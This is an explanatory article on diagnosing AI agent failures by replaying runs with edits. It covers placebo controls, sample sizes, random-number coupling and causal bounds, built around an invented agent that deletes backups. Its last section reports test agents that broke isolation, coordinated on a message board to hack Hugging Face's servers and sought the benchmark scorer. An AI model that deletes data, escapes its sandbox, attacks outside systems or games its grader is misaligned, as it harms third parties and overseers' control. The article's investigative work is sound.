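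One of the successful reruns also shows why it helps to read the continuations. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original run failed because the pages the agent opened didn't contain the weather data. In the rerun, the agent didn't find the data either, but it guessed 30% from general knowledge, and the automatic grader accepted the answer.

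*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) presents a benchmark that includes the missing control. A language model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action to test at that step.

1. The software restores the simulated environment, the back office of an online shop, to its state before that step. It does this by prefix re-execution and checks that every result matches the log byte for byte.
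2. It executes the proposed action, and the original agent continues by itself. This happens five times.
3. It restores the same state again, executes the agent's *original* action, and lets the agent continue another five times. Canale and Soulis call this the paired placebo.
4. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original one.

As a baseline, Canale and Soulis restarted each failed run at a random step with the agent's own action. The agents then succeeded 27.7% of the time, which would look like a respectable repair rate without the placebo, but the effect relative to the placebo was −0.6 percentage points, or practically nothing. The best of 13 diagnosing models scored 51.3 points.

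Canale and Soulis used only runs whose outcome was fairly stable. They considered a failure only if the agent failed the task in at least two of three separate attempts. They then replayed each candidate five times, unedited, from its first irreversible action, such as a refund. They kept a failure if at most one of the five replays succeeded, and a success if at least four did. They kept 103 of the 143 candidates: 62 of the 78 failures and 41 of the 65 successes. The 62 failures succeeded in an average of 3.5% of unedited replays.

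That rate is low partly because of how the cases were selected, so it doesn't show that agents rarely recover by themselves. The filter removed more than a quarter of the candidates. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, they found three that seemed systematic, but the agent succeeded in 60%, 80% and 80% of the unedited replays. Benchmark builders can discard such cases, but someone investigating agent 7 has to measure how stable its behavior is.

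The control must also start from the same fork point as the edited runs. Reruns of the 62 failed episodes succeeded 3.5% of the time when they started at the first irreversible action, but 27.7% of the time when they started at random steps, probably because many of the random steps came earlier, when the agent could still change course.

### What answers the tool calls

After the fork, agent 7 will run commands that must return results. The safest option is to actually run the tools in a restored sandbox, an isolated copy of the disk and programs. Each continuation needs its own copy, or the first one to delete the backups would remove them for the rest. A sandbox can't restore outside services, though. In *Repair or Resample?*, one original run received a normal reply from Wikipedia's servers, but its replay received an error for sending too many requests. Liu and Li also warn that hidden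 state, irreversible operations and changing services limit how precise such comparisons can be.

Another option is to return recorded replies when the agent makes the same request as before. *AgentCheck*, a workbench for testing agents, does this until the agent departs from the recording, then sends later calls to the live tools. This reduces the number of live calls and keeps outside services constant up to that point. The requests have to be identical, since a reply about one folder can't be relied on for another. Even a reply to an identical request can be out of date if the agent has changed something in the meantime.

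Recorded replies can also bias the comparison. Agent 7 will probably repeat its original commands more often with the note in place than without it, so the unedited arm will get more recorded replies and the edited arm more live ones. If the live service has changed since the incident, the comparison will mix the effect of that change with the effect of the note. It is better to apply one rule to both arms from the fork point on, such as running every local command in the sandbox and answering every call to a given outside service from the same saved copy.

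Simulated tools are the third option. ReplayRCA uses a simulated shop where each result depends only on the stored data and the request, and Shah also used mocked tools. Simulated tools can't harm anyone and are easy to restore, but they may behave differently from the real ones in a way that matters. If the real backup program blocks deletion of the only remaining copy of a database but the simulated one doesn't, both arms will show too many deletions.

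### The result for agent 7

The deletion rates in earlier examples were illustrations. In the finished experiment, agent 7 deletes the backups in 82 of 100 unedited continuations and in 31 of 100 continuations without agent 3's sentence.

The investigator should check the disk to determine whether the agent deleted the backups, because the agent's final message may be wrong. Shah also prefers fixed rules to a language model's judgment, which adds its own noise. Some continuations may reach the step limit with the backups intact. The investigator can reasonably count these as no deletion if they decide to do so beforehand and report the number in each arm.

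The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates:

0.82 − 0.31 = 0.51, or 51 percentage points

If the continuations are independent, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 100 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 100) ≈ 0.060

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 points, on each side of the estimate, so it runs from about 39 to 63 points. If the investigator had used the original log as the control, they would have compared one deletion in one run, a rate of 100%, with 31% and attributed 69 points to the note. That figure is 18 points higher because it leaves out the runs in which agent 7 reads the note and doesn't delete the backups.

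The interval covers only random variation among these 200 continuations, not errors from a faulty restoration or a tool that behaves differently. If the investigator repeats the experiment for all nine agents that deleted their backups, they shouldn't treat the runs as 900 independent observations per arm, because continuations of one episode share its history. For a claim about agents in general, the number of episodes therefore matters as well as the number of runs.

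### How many continuations are enough

Suppose the investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rates in the two arms are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of continuations needed per arm is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

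| True rates | Difference | Continuations per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 82% and 31% | 51 points | About 11 |
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | About 95 |
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | About 390 |
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | About 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.1 points | About 23,500 |

Detecting a difference of 20 points therefore takes about 100 runs per arm. Rates of 60% and 40% are the hardest case for a difference of that size, because rates near 50% vary most from sample to sample. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Agent 7's effect is so large that about a dozen runs per arm would probably have revealed it, but the investigator couldn't know that in advance, and the interval would have been about three times as wide with so few runs.

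The last two rows cover rare behavior. In both, the note doubles the deletion rate, which an operator would want to know, but most runs in either arm end without a deletion and contribute little information. At a true rate of 1%, 100 continuations have a 37% chance of including no deletions. After 100 runs with no deletion, the 95% interval for the rate still extends to 3.6%.

An investigator who can't do thousands of runs could measure a more common event that usually precedes the deletion, such as agent 7 making a list of backups to remove. The result would be an estimate of the effect on how often agent 7 makes that list, and the investigator would need separate evidence that making the list leads to deletions.

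Five continuations per arm, as in ReplayRCA, are enough for an average over 62 episodes. Canale and Soulis found that using only one of the five changed a model's score by 3.2 points on average. But five are very few for a single episode. In one case, the agent's email to a customer had failed the automatic check. The agent succeeded in five of five continuations after most models' corrections and in one of five with the placebo. Even this difference is barely significant (*p* = 0.048, exact test), and the 95% interval for the placebo's success rate runs from 4% to 62%.

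Five runs are also too few to filter episodes reliably. Agent 7 leaves the backups alone in about 18% of unedited runs, which is below ReplayRCA's limit of 20%. But there is about a 22% chance that it would leave them alone in two or more of five runs, and the benchmark would then reject its episode as unstable.

### Cost and the choice of fork point

The whole ReplayRCA study, including pilots, used 66,074 model calls, with 822 million input tokens and 141 million output tokens. Its 6,258 continuations averaged 6.3 steps each. At those averages, agent 7's 200 continuations would need about 1,260 calls and 16 million input tokens. This estimate is rough because the averages include calls to the diagnosing models, and agent 7 may take many more steps. Canale and Soulis used small models as agents, and estimate that a frontier model would need 10 to 100 times as much compute.

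The investigator can save some of this by stopping a continuation as soon as the backups are gone, since nothing later can change the outcome. Forking later also makes each continuation shorter and less variable. *Repair or Resample?* found that restoring the first two or three events before letting the system continue reproduced the original failure 9.8 points more often than starting from scratch. With at least nine restored events, the difference was 25.7 points.

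The fork point still has to come before Agent 7 reads the note, ideally just before. Forking earlier would repeat steps unrelated to the note, and in some continuations the agent might never open the file, which would dilute the measured effect.

### When to stop

The investigator should keep to the number of runs set in advance. If they check for significance after every ten runs per arm and stop at the first significant result, an edit with no effect has about a 19% chance of appearing to work by the hundredth run, instead of 5%. Interim checks are fine if the investigator plans the number of checks and applies a stricter threshold at each.

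Stopping at the first *good* run is worse. The baseline methods in *Repair or Resample?* made up to three attempts and stopped after one success. That is sensible for completing a task, but with the note in place, agent 7 would have a 45% chance of leaving the backups alone at least once in three attempts.

The investigator should also alternate between the arms instead of finishing one before starting the other, so that any change to a hosted model affects both.

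### Finding the step that decided the outcome

Comparing two arms answers a question about one suspected input. Sometimes the investigator has no suspect and wants to know which step of the episode to look at. Shah's Causal Agent Replay, released in June 2026, is designed for this. It can intervene on a step in five ways:

| Intervention | What changes | Example for agent 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The model makes the same decision again, with nothing edited | Rerun the step after it read the note |
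| Action | The investigator dictates the action | List the backups instead of deleting them |
| Observation | A tool returns a different result | The notes file without agent 3's sentence |
| Context | The history up to that step | Remove every mention of the advice |
| Policy | The model, from that step on | Let a newer model continue |

The search works by resampling. For each step, the tool keeps everything before it as recorded, lets the model decide that step again, and runs the agent to the end many times. If the bad outcome becomes less common than in the original run, the model could have decided differently at that step.

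Resampling an early step also resamples all the later ones, which makes the early step's own effect hard to isolate. Suppose agent 7 checks the disk usage at step 2, writes a plan to clear old backups at step 5, and issues the command at step 7. Resampling step 7 leads to deletion every time, because the plan is already in the context. Resampling step 5 leads to deletion in 84% of runs, and resampling step 2 in 80%. Step 2 has the largest measured effect, although checking the disk usage did no harm, because resampling from there gives the agent another chance to write a different plan.

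Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which picks the *latest* step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that is step 5, the last point where a new decision could still save the backups.

The rule is sensible, but its result can depend on the number of runs. If resampling step 6 saved the backups in 2% of runs, 100 continuations would usually be too few to detect the effect. With 1,000, the investigator would probably detect it, and the point of commitment would move from step 5 to step 6. The rule also identifies a decision but not the reason for it, so the investigator still has to edit the note or the alert to find out which one led to the plan at step 5.

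#### Dividing the blame between steps

Resampling one step at a time can't divide responsibility between steps that cause a failure only together. Shah instead uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of failure when the steps in the set *S* keep their original actions and the model chooses the other actions again. The investigator adds steps to *S* one at a time until all are fixed to their original actions. A step's Shapley value is the average increase in *v*(*S*) when that step is added, taken over all possible orders.

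Shah tested this on a synthetic model with three steps, in which the outcome is bad only if the first two both go wrong. The result follows from a short calculation with a 30% chance that each goes wrong when resampled:

- With neither step fixed, the probability of failure is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
- With one of them fixed to its bad action, it is 0.30.
- With both fixed, it is 1.

A step that comes first in the order adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21, and one that comes second adds 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The average is 0.455 for each step, and the two values add up to 0.91, the whole difference between failing for certain and failing 9% of the time. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45, almost zero for the irrelevant third step, and a total of 0.909. Resampling one step at a time would instead assign 0.91 to the first step, because the second gets rerolled as well, and 0.70 to the second. Those values add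 up to 1.61, far more than the actual difference of 0.91.

The number of sets doubles with each added step, so 20 steps have more than a million sets. The program therefore samples random orders and stops at a fixed budget.

Shah validated both methods only on synthetic models with a known answer. In another three-step model, the point-of-commitment rule correctly picked the middle step. These tests are necessary and show that the calculations work, but a real agent raises a problem that such simple models may not. Fixing step 7 while the model decides step 5 again can produce a contradictory history, such as one in which the agent plans to keep the backups and then deletes them. The Shapley value would include the agent's reaction to that contradiction.

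*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) handles joint causes differently, by looking for every minimal set of repairs that would prevent the failure. If agent 7 deletes the backups only when it has both the note and the alert, there are two sets, since removing either input is enough. If each input suffices alone, there is one set, which contains both. These sets are more useful than a pair of percentages to someone deciding what to fix, but the evaluation so far covers only simulated workflows and 24 arithmetic problems with real agents.

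#### The shortest beginning that leads to failure

*Before the Fall* describes a related method called Delta-MFP (for "minimal failing prefixes"). It compares the probability of failure from some point in a run with the probability from the start. If failure is already likely at the start, the agent probably can't do the task, and there may be no decisive step. If failure becomes much more likely partway through, something up to that point probably contributed to it. Delta-MFP is meant to show how early the run had gone wrong, whereas Shah's rule is meant to identify the last chance to avoid the failure.

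On 25 natural failures by small local models, Delta-MFP identified a failure point after the start in 13, classified five as failures from the beginning, and called seven unstable. On 50 runs in which the experimenters had subtly altered the evidence, memory or arguments, it identified such a point in only seven, and 23 were unstable. One strength of the method is that it doesn't always name a step. For agent 7, it might show that deletion became more likely around the time the agent read the notes file. But the comparison doesn't hold everything else constant, so it could suggest that the note mattered without isolating its effect.

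### Giving both versions the same luck

So far, each continuation has had its own random draws. An investigator with a pathwise question wants to rerun the original episode without the note but with the *same* draws. Investigators usually try to do this with Gumbel-max coupling.

The method uses the second kind of sampling described earlier, in which the program adds a random amount to each token's score and picks the highest total. For token *t* with probability *p*(*t*), the total is

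log *p*(*t*) + *g*(*t*), where *g*(*t*) = −log(−log *u*(*t*))

and *u*(*t*) is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each token. The random amounts *g* follow what is called a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token wins with exactly its own probability. To couple two runs, the program keeps the values of *g* from the first and combines them with the second run's probabilities.

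Suppose agent 7's next word is either "delete" or "list", and that removing the note lowers the probability of "delete" from 60% to 30%. The random amounts were 0.9 for "delete" and 0.2 for "list".

| Token | Total with the note | Total without the note |
|---|---|---|
| delete | log 0.6 + 0.9 = 0.39 | log 0.3 + 0.9 = −0.30 |
| list | log 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.72 | log 0.7 + 0.2 = −0.16 |

With the note, the agent writes "delete". Without it, the same random amounts give "list". If the random amount for "delete" had been 1.5, the agent would have written "delete" both times. Over many draws, removing the note would change "delete" to "list" in half of the cases where the agent wrote "delete" with the note.

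Oberst and Sontag (2019) proposed the method in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* to ask what would have happened to a particular patient under another treatment. They showed that it has a property they call counterfactual stability, which means that the outcome can switch from *i* to *j* only if the edit raises *j*'s probability by a larger factor than *i*'s. If an edit raised the probability of "delete" from 60% to 70%, and raised no other option's probability by a larger factor, a run that wrote "delete" before would do so again.

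Other ways of sharing random numbers don't have this property. In Oberst and Sontag's example, four outcomes have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and the second one occurs. Changing the treatment changes the probabilities to 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. If the program picks an outcome by adding up the probabilities in order until the total exceeds a shared random number, the outcome switches to the third, even though that one has become less likely. If the last two outcomes are listed in the opposite order, it switches to the fourth.

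Each outcome has the same probability under every one of these procedures, so no amount of data from separate runs can show which one describes nature. An agent's operator has an advantage over a doctor here, because the sampling program is known. But the pathwise answer then depends on which procedure that program uses. The note might turn out to have been necessary for the deletion if the software samples by adding up probabilities, but unnecessary if it samples by adding random amounts, even though agent 7 behaves the same on average with both.

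#### When the texts diverge

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) applied the coupling to generated text in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. They saved the state of the random number generator at each position and recomputed the random amounts when needed, which avoided storing one for every token in the vocabulary at every position. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same kind of coupling to generate altered versions of students' writing. If nobody saved the generator's state, Oberst and Sontag's method can still draw random amounts consistent with the logged choices, but each set of draws may give a different counterfactual.

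In one experiment, Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a golden island. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh random numbers, the new story departed from the old one after a few words. When they reused the original random numbers, the story stayed identical for longer, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and was reunited with him, while Lyra had ended up alone. Over 4,000 regenerated texts per setting, the versions that reused the random numbers were closer to the originals on average than those that used fresh ones.

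The coupling assigns random numbers by position, so the 40th token of the second run uses the same ones as the 40th token of the first. As long as the two texts are identical up to that point, both runs face the same decision with the same random numbers. Now suppose the unedited agent writes "delete the old backups" and the edited one writes "first delete the old backups". After the extra word, the random numbers used to choose "old" in one run are used to choose "the" in the other, so the runs no longer share them at the same decisions. Each run is still a valid sample of what agent 7 might do, but comparing the two is little more informative than comparing two independent runs.

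Better software wouldn't remove this limit, because two different plans don't have matching decisions to pair up. Even before the texts diverge, the stability property is open to dispute. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that its suitability depends on the application and that it can allow some of the counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. The property also isn't guaranteed when the program samples from only the most likely tokens, which is a common setting.

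For the distributional question, coupling helps mainly because paired runs can give a narrower interval, and the gain is small. In the best case for agent 7, all 31 deletions without the note occur in pairs where it also deletes the backups with the note. The 95% interval would then extend about 10 points either way instead of 12, and real pairs that diverge after a few dozen tokens would gain less. Coupling is most useful if the deletion comes within a sentence or two of reading the note. If agent 7 first spends several steps examining the disk, two hundred independent continuations are simpler and nearly as precise, though they can only put bounds on whether the note was necessary in the original run.

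## Deciding what the result shows about the cause

Removing agent 3's sentence lowered agent 7's deletion rate from 82% to 31%, so the sentence made deletion more likely. The remaining deletions could be due to the alert, or agent 7 might sometimes clear old backups whatever it has read. To find out, the investigator has to remove the alert as well.

### Four arms instead of two

At the fork point used so far, the alert is already in agent 7's context and has shaped its first steps, so all four arms must start earlier, just before the alert arrives. In two of them, a routine message of the same length replaces the alert. The disk is still nearly full in every arm, and agent 7 may notice that on its own.

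Without an alert, agent 7 may also have no reason to open the notes file. The program can solve this by showing agent 7 the file at step 4 in every arm, with or without agent 3's sentence. The comparison then leaves out any effect the alert has by prompting agent 7 to open the file.

Suppose each arm has 100 runs and the two arms with the alert give the same rates as before. The table shows how many runs end in deletion.

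| | With the alert | Without the alert |
|---|---|---|
| With the note | 82 | 58 |
| Without the note | 31 | 3 |

The note and the alert both cause deletions. The note adds 51 percentage points to the deletion rate when the alert is present and 55 when it is absent. The alert adds 24 points with the note and 28 without it. Agent 7 almost never deletes the backups when it has received neither, so the alert accounts for nearly all of the 31% deletion rate when only the alert is present.

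The note has the larger effect here. On average, it adds 53 points and the alert adds 26, a difference of 27 points (95% interval about 14 to 40). This ranking applies only to these two texts, since a more urgent alert or a vaguer note could reverse it.

Whether the two inputs reinforce each other depends on the comparison. If their separate effects simply add to the 3%, agent 7 would delete the backups in 3 + 55 + 28 = 86% of the runs with both, slightly more than the actual 82%. If each input instead has its own independent chance of setting off a deletion, agent 7 would keep the backups in 0.42 × 0.69 / 0.97, or 30%, of those runs and delete them in 70%. The actual rate is 12 points above that 70%, with an interval from about 1 to 23 points. This is weak evidence that the inputs work together, perhaps because the alert makes agent 7 look for space and agent 7 learns from the note where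 to find some.

### When either input is enough, or both are needed

Other results would have meant something quite different. The numbers in this table are also made up.

| Pattern | Note and alert | Note only | Alert only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the note matters | 82 | 81 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the alert matters | 82 | 4 | 81 | 3 |
| Either is enough (overdetermination) | 82 | 80 | 79 | 3 |
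| Both are needed (joint necessity) | 82 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Overdetermination is the pattern most likely to mislead an investigator. Removing only the note lowers the deletion rate by 3 points and removing only the alert lowers it by 2, changes too small to distinguish from chance with 100 runs per arm. Testing each input only on its own would therefore make both look harmless. Only the arm that removes both inputs shows that they caused nearly all of the deletions.

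When two inputs are jointly necessary, removing either one almost stops the behavior. Measured in separate experiments, the note would account for 78 points and the alert for 77, although there are only 79 points to explain. Both figures are correct, but adding them would count the same deletions twice.

Fixing one input is enough under joint necessity, but overdetermination requires fixing both. Shapley values would not show this difference, because they are 40 points for the note and 39 for the alert in both patterns. The investigator should therefore report all four rates.

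Each additional suspect input doubles the number of arms, so three inputs need eight arms and five need 32. With many suspects, it makes sense to start with two arms, one with all of them and one with none. If both arms have about the same deletion rate, the cause is probably something else, unless some of the inputs encourage deletion and others discourage it.

### Whether agent 7 would have kept the backups

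The four rates describe what agent 7 tends to do, but they don't answer the pathwise question about the original run. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the relevant quantity the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of paired runs, that chance factors in each run determine what agent 7 would do both with and without the note. Each run is then one of four kinds, and different mixtures of these kinds fit the measured rates. The table shows the two most extreme mixtures, per 100 runs.

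| What agent 7 would do | Fewest runs that need the note | Most runs that need the note |
|---|---|---|
| Delete with or without the note | 31 | 13 |
| Delete only with the note | 51 | 69 |
| Delete only without the note | 0 | 18 |
| Keep the backups either way | 18 | 0 |

In both columns, 82 runs end in deletion with the note and 31 without it. The note was necessary in 51 of the 82 deletions in one column and in 69 of the 82 in the other. If *p*₁ is the deletion rate with the note and *p*₀ the lower rate without it, Tian and Pearl's bounds on the probability of necessity (PN) are

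(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁

For agent 7, this gives 0.51 / 0.82 = 0.62 and 0.69 / 0.82 = 0.84. The note was therefore probably necessary, but the chance that agent 7 would have deleted the backups without it is between 16% and 38%.

Tian and Pearl point out that courts have often held a harmful exposure responsible if it more than doubles the risk. They consider this a conservative reading of the "more probable than not" standard, because the probability of necessity must then be above one half. The note multiplies agent 7's risk by about 2.6.

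#### Why more runs don't settle it

Both bounds are estimates. With 100 runs per arm, the 95% interval for the lower bound extends down to about 0.49, and the interval for the upper bound extends up to about 0.99. With 10,000 runs per arm, these limits would be about 0.61 and 0.85. More runs could not narrow the range further than 0.62 to 0.84, because each run either contains the note or doesn't, and the investigator never observes what the same luck would have produced in the other version. The data therefore can't distinguish between the two columns of the table.

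#### The assumptions

The bounds require that the chance factors in a run don't depend on whether it contains the note. Tian and Pearl call this exogeneity. It holds for the continuations because the investigator decides which of them contain the note. To apply the result to the original run, the investigator must also assume that this run was like the unedited continuations, which requires that they used the same model and started from a faithfully restored state.

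Selecting agent 7 because it deleted the backups does not bias the estimate, since the probability of necessity is defined only for runs that end in deletion. The estimate could be biased if agent 7 was selected because its reasoning quoted the note, since runs that quote the note may depend on it more than other runs do.

The idea that each run has a definite outcome in both versions is also an assumption. What a model "would have written" depends on how the program reuses its random draws, as the earlier examples of shared random numbers showed. The bounds hold for every way of reusing them, which is one reason they are so wide.

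The probability is exactly 0.62 if the note never prevents a deletion that would otherwise have happened. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It corresponds to the zero in the left column of the table. The assumption is doubtful for a long agent episode, even though the note says that old backups are safe to clear. The note might lead agent 7 to ask agent 3 which backups it meant, and the reply might stop the deletion. Even without that exchange, the two versions soon contain different text, and the same random draws can then lead to a deletion only in the version without the note.

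If chance affected the two versions independently, the probability of necessity would be 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The true value lies between 0.62 and 0.69 if runs that end in deletion without the note are at least as likely as other runs to end in deletion with it. This assumption seems plausible, but an investigator who relies on it should say so.

Tian and Pearl also give a partial test of monotonicity. It uses ordinary episodes in which some agents happen to read the note and others don't. If the note never prevents a deletion, the overall deletion rate in those episodes must lie between the two experimental rates, here 31% and 82%. A rate outside that range means either the assumption is wrong or the ordinary episodes differ from the replayed one, but a rate inside it does little to confirm the assumption.

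#### Bounds from all four arms

The same formula gives bounds for the alert and for both inputs together.

| Input removed | Deletion rate without it | Probability that agent 7 would have kept the backups |
|---|---|---|
| Note | 31% | 62–84% |
| Alert | 58% | 29–51% |
| Both | 3% | 96–100% |

The investigator can therefore be much more confident that the note and the alert together led to the deletion than that either one was necessary. The probabilities that each was necessary can add up to more than 100%, because some deletions may have needed both.

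*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends such bounds to causes with more than two values, so the four combinations of note and alert can be treated as a single cause. By its formulas, the probability that agent 7 needed *both* inputs could be anywhere from 0 to 51%. With the joint-necessity numbers from the earlier table, it would be at least 89%.

#### What does narrow the range

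Measuring other variables in the runs can narrow bounds that additional runs can't. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds this way. The four-arm runs start before the alert, so their histories differ by the time agent 7 reads the notes file. Suppose that in half of the runs with the alert, agent 7 has already written a plan to free up space by then.

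| Before reading the notes file | Deletion rate with the note | Deletion rate without it | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has a plan | 98% | 60% | 0.39–0.41 |
| Has no plan | 66% | 2% | 0.97–1.00 |
| All runs | 82% | 31% | 0.62–0.65 |

The overall rates are the same as before, but the range for all runs has shrunk from 0.62–0.84 to 0.62–0.65. These numbers are unusually favorable, and in many cases the groups would differ less and the range would shrink less.

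The rows for the two groups are even more useful, because the log shows which group the original run belonged to. The note was almost certainly necessary if agent 7 had no plan before it read the notes file, and probably unnecessary if it already had one. Forking the run just before agent 7 reads the notes file achieves the same thing, since every continuation then has the original run's history up to that point.

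*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) notes that Tian and Pearl's bounds assume nothing about how the causes are connected. Knowing some of those connections can also tighten the bounds, because it rules out some of the mixtures that would otherwise fit the data.

### The other eight agents

Agent 7's replay tests the note's effect in one episode. The other eight agents that deleted backups use the same model, but they had different disks and histories and may have received different messages from other agents. One may have planned to clear its backups before it opened the notes file. The alert alone may have led another to delete its backups.

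The overall count of nine deletions doesn't show whether the twelve agents were equally likely to delete their backups. If all twelve had agent 7's deletion rate of 82%, there would be a 37% chance of nine or fewer deletions, so the count is consistent with equal rates. But the count would also be nine if nine agents were certain to delete their backups and three were certain to keep them.

The operator can first use the log to set aside any agent that deleted its backups before the advice could have reached it. If the budget allows, the investigator should then replay all the rest. This may take fewer runs than it seems, because an effect as large as agent 7's can be detected with only about 11 runs per arm. At 20 runs per arm, the other eight agents would require 320 continuations. These would be more useful than another 320 runs of agent 7, which would provide no information about the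 others.

If replaying all eight agents is impractical, the investigator should choose some at random. Suppose the investigator draws three, and the note mattered to all three. If it mattered to only three of the eight, the chance of drawing exactly those would be 1 in 56, or about 2%, so it probably mattered to at least four. The same three results would be much weaker evidence if the investigator had picked the agents whose reasoning mentioned the note most often.

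Besides the randomly chosen episodes, the earliest deletion is worth replaying because no other agent's deletion could have influenced it. An episode in which the agent kept its backups is also worth replaying. If that agent deletes them in 80% of unedited continuations, it kept them the first time by chance. If it almost never deletes them, something in its history may have kept it from doing so, and the operator might be able to give the other agents the same protection.

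Some episodes will fail the restoration check, as about a quarter did in Shen and colleagues' study of coding agents. Those that fail may differ from the rest, for example by using more outside services. The investigator should report how many failed and not replace them with easier ones without saying so.

### When removing the note changes nothing

If the deletion rate is about the same in both arms, the note may have had no effect, or the experiment may have been unable to detect one.

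With few runs, even a large effect can go unnoticed. Suppose agent 7 deletes the backups in 16 of 20 runs with the note and 13 of 20 without it. The difference of 15 points isn't statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −12 to 42 points, so the result is compatible with no effect and with an effect almost as large as the one in the main experiment. A claim that the note made little difference needs a much narrower interval. If the agent deletes the backups in about 80% of runs in both arms, narrowing the interval to 5 points either side of the estimate takes about 500 runs per arm.

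A poor restoration can hide an effect no matter how many runs there are. If the restored clock makes every backup look two days old, agent 7 may delete them in 2 of 100 runs with the note and 1 of 100 without it. If the clock makes them all look years old, the figures might be 98 and 97. In both cases, the wrong dates almost entirely determine what the agent does, so the note can have little effect. The first number to check is therefore the deletion rate in the unedited arm, which keeps the note. A rate of 2% means either that the original deletion was unlikely or that the restoration lost whatever led to it.

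As a precaution, the investigator could run a third arm with an edit that ought to reduce deletions, such as changing the note to "Do not delete any backups." If this warning makes deletions much rarer, agent 7 responds to the contents of the notes file, and the finding that agent 3's sentence had no effect becomes more credible. If the warning changes nothing, the edit or the restoration may be faulty. For example, the agent might be reading another copy of the file.

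The edit may also have left the advice in a summary or in another agent's message, or the alert may have been enough by itself. The four-arm design can detect whether the alert was enough, but not whether the advice remained elsewhere.

Finally, the note can matter in individual runs without changing the average. In the overdetermination example, removing the note reduced the deletion rate only from 82% to 79%. Under the bounds, the note could still have been necessary for up to 26% of the deletions if it also prevented deletions in other runs. A null result is therefore good evidence that cleaning up the notes file won't reduce deletions while the alert stays as it is, but weaker evidence about what happened in one particular run.

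### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident raises the same question as the invented case, on a much larger scale. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining it for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

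OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 took part in the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness.

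The message board was a shared input, so the attack could have spread by contagion. The impossible tasks affected many agents separately, which makes them a possible common cause. One agent gave both reasons for continuing with the attack: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

#### What the records suggest

The timing suggests that the board, rather than the tasks, led agents to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in. The share of agents taking part rose rapidly from about 20% once an agent had confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The board carried new information at that point, but the agents' tasks were the same.

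The analysis covers only agents that used the board, so it has no comparison group of agents without the board. Counting participants therefore can't separate the two causes, just as counting deletions couldn't when all twelve agents had access to the note.

The impossible tasks also helped to create the board. Agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had such tasks, and the agent that started the main board did so to ask for help with one. Part of the tasks' effect may have come through the board. In the invented case, the alert may similarly have prompted agent 3's note, since the agent wrote it after receiving the alert.

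It is also unclear how much depended on that one founder. Other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, so without the founder's first message, the agents might have gathered there instead. An investigator who removed only that message and found no change would learn little about whether a board was necessary at all.

An AI system classified the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it could assign several motives to each agent. It identified getting access to the benchmark's automatic scorer or information about it as a motive for 97 agents, and getting solutions or records of earlier attempts for 89. It also identified another agent's assignment or a division of labor as a motive for 25, and helping other agents for 21. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to inspect these classifications in detail. Even if the classifications are accurate,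 the reason a model writes down may not be what made it act.

The agents' interest in the scorer suggests a third cause. They had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's version didn't make that check. A sentence in the instructions about how scoring worked might have removed one of the main motives for the attack, and a replay could test this.

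#### Whether anyone reran the agents

Wijk and colleagues used AI systems to search about 1,300 transcripts for particular kinds of behavior, and they traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They describe no reruns of the agents. On whether the benchmark contributed, they say that an impossible task drives an agent to explore widely for ways to cheat, which can lead it to the board. This explanation fits the order of events and is probably right, but it comes from reading what the agents did, so it doesn't show how many agents would have joined if their tasks had been solvable.

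The investigators couldn't have tested this on the main model, because they couldn't send it requests. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of this model, a research model that OpenAI calls HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"). OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't send it requests either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted access to it.

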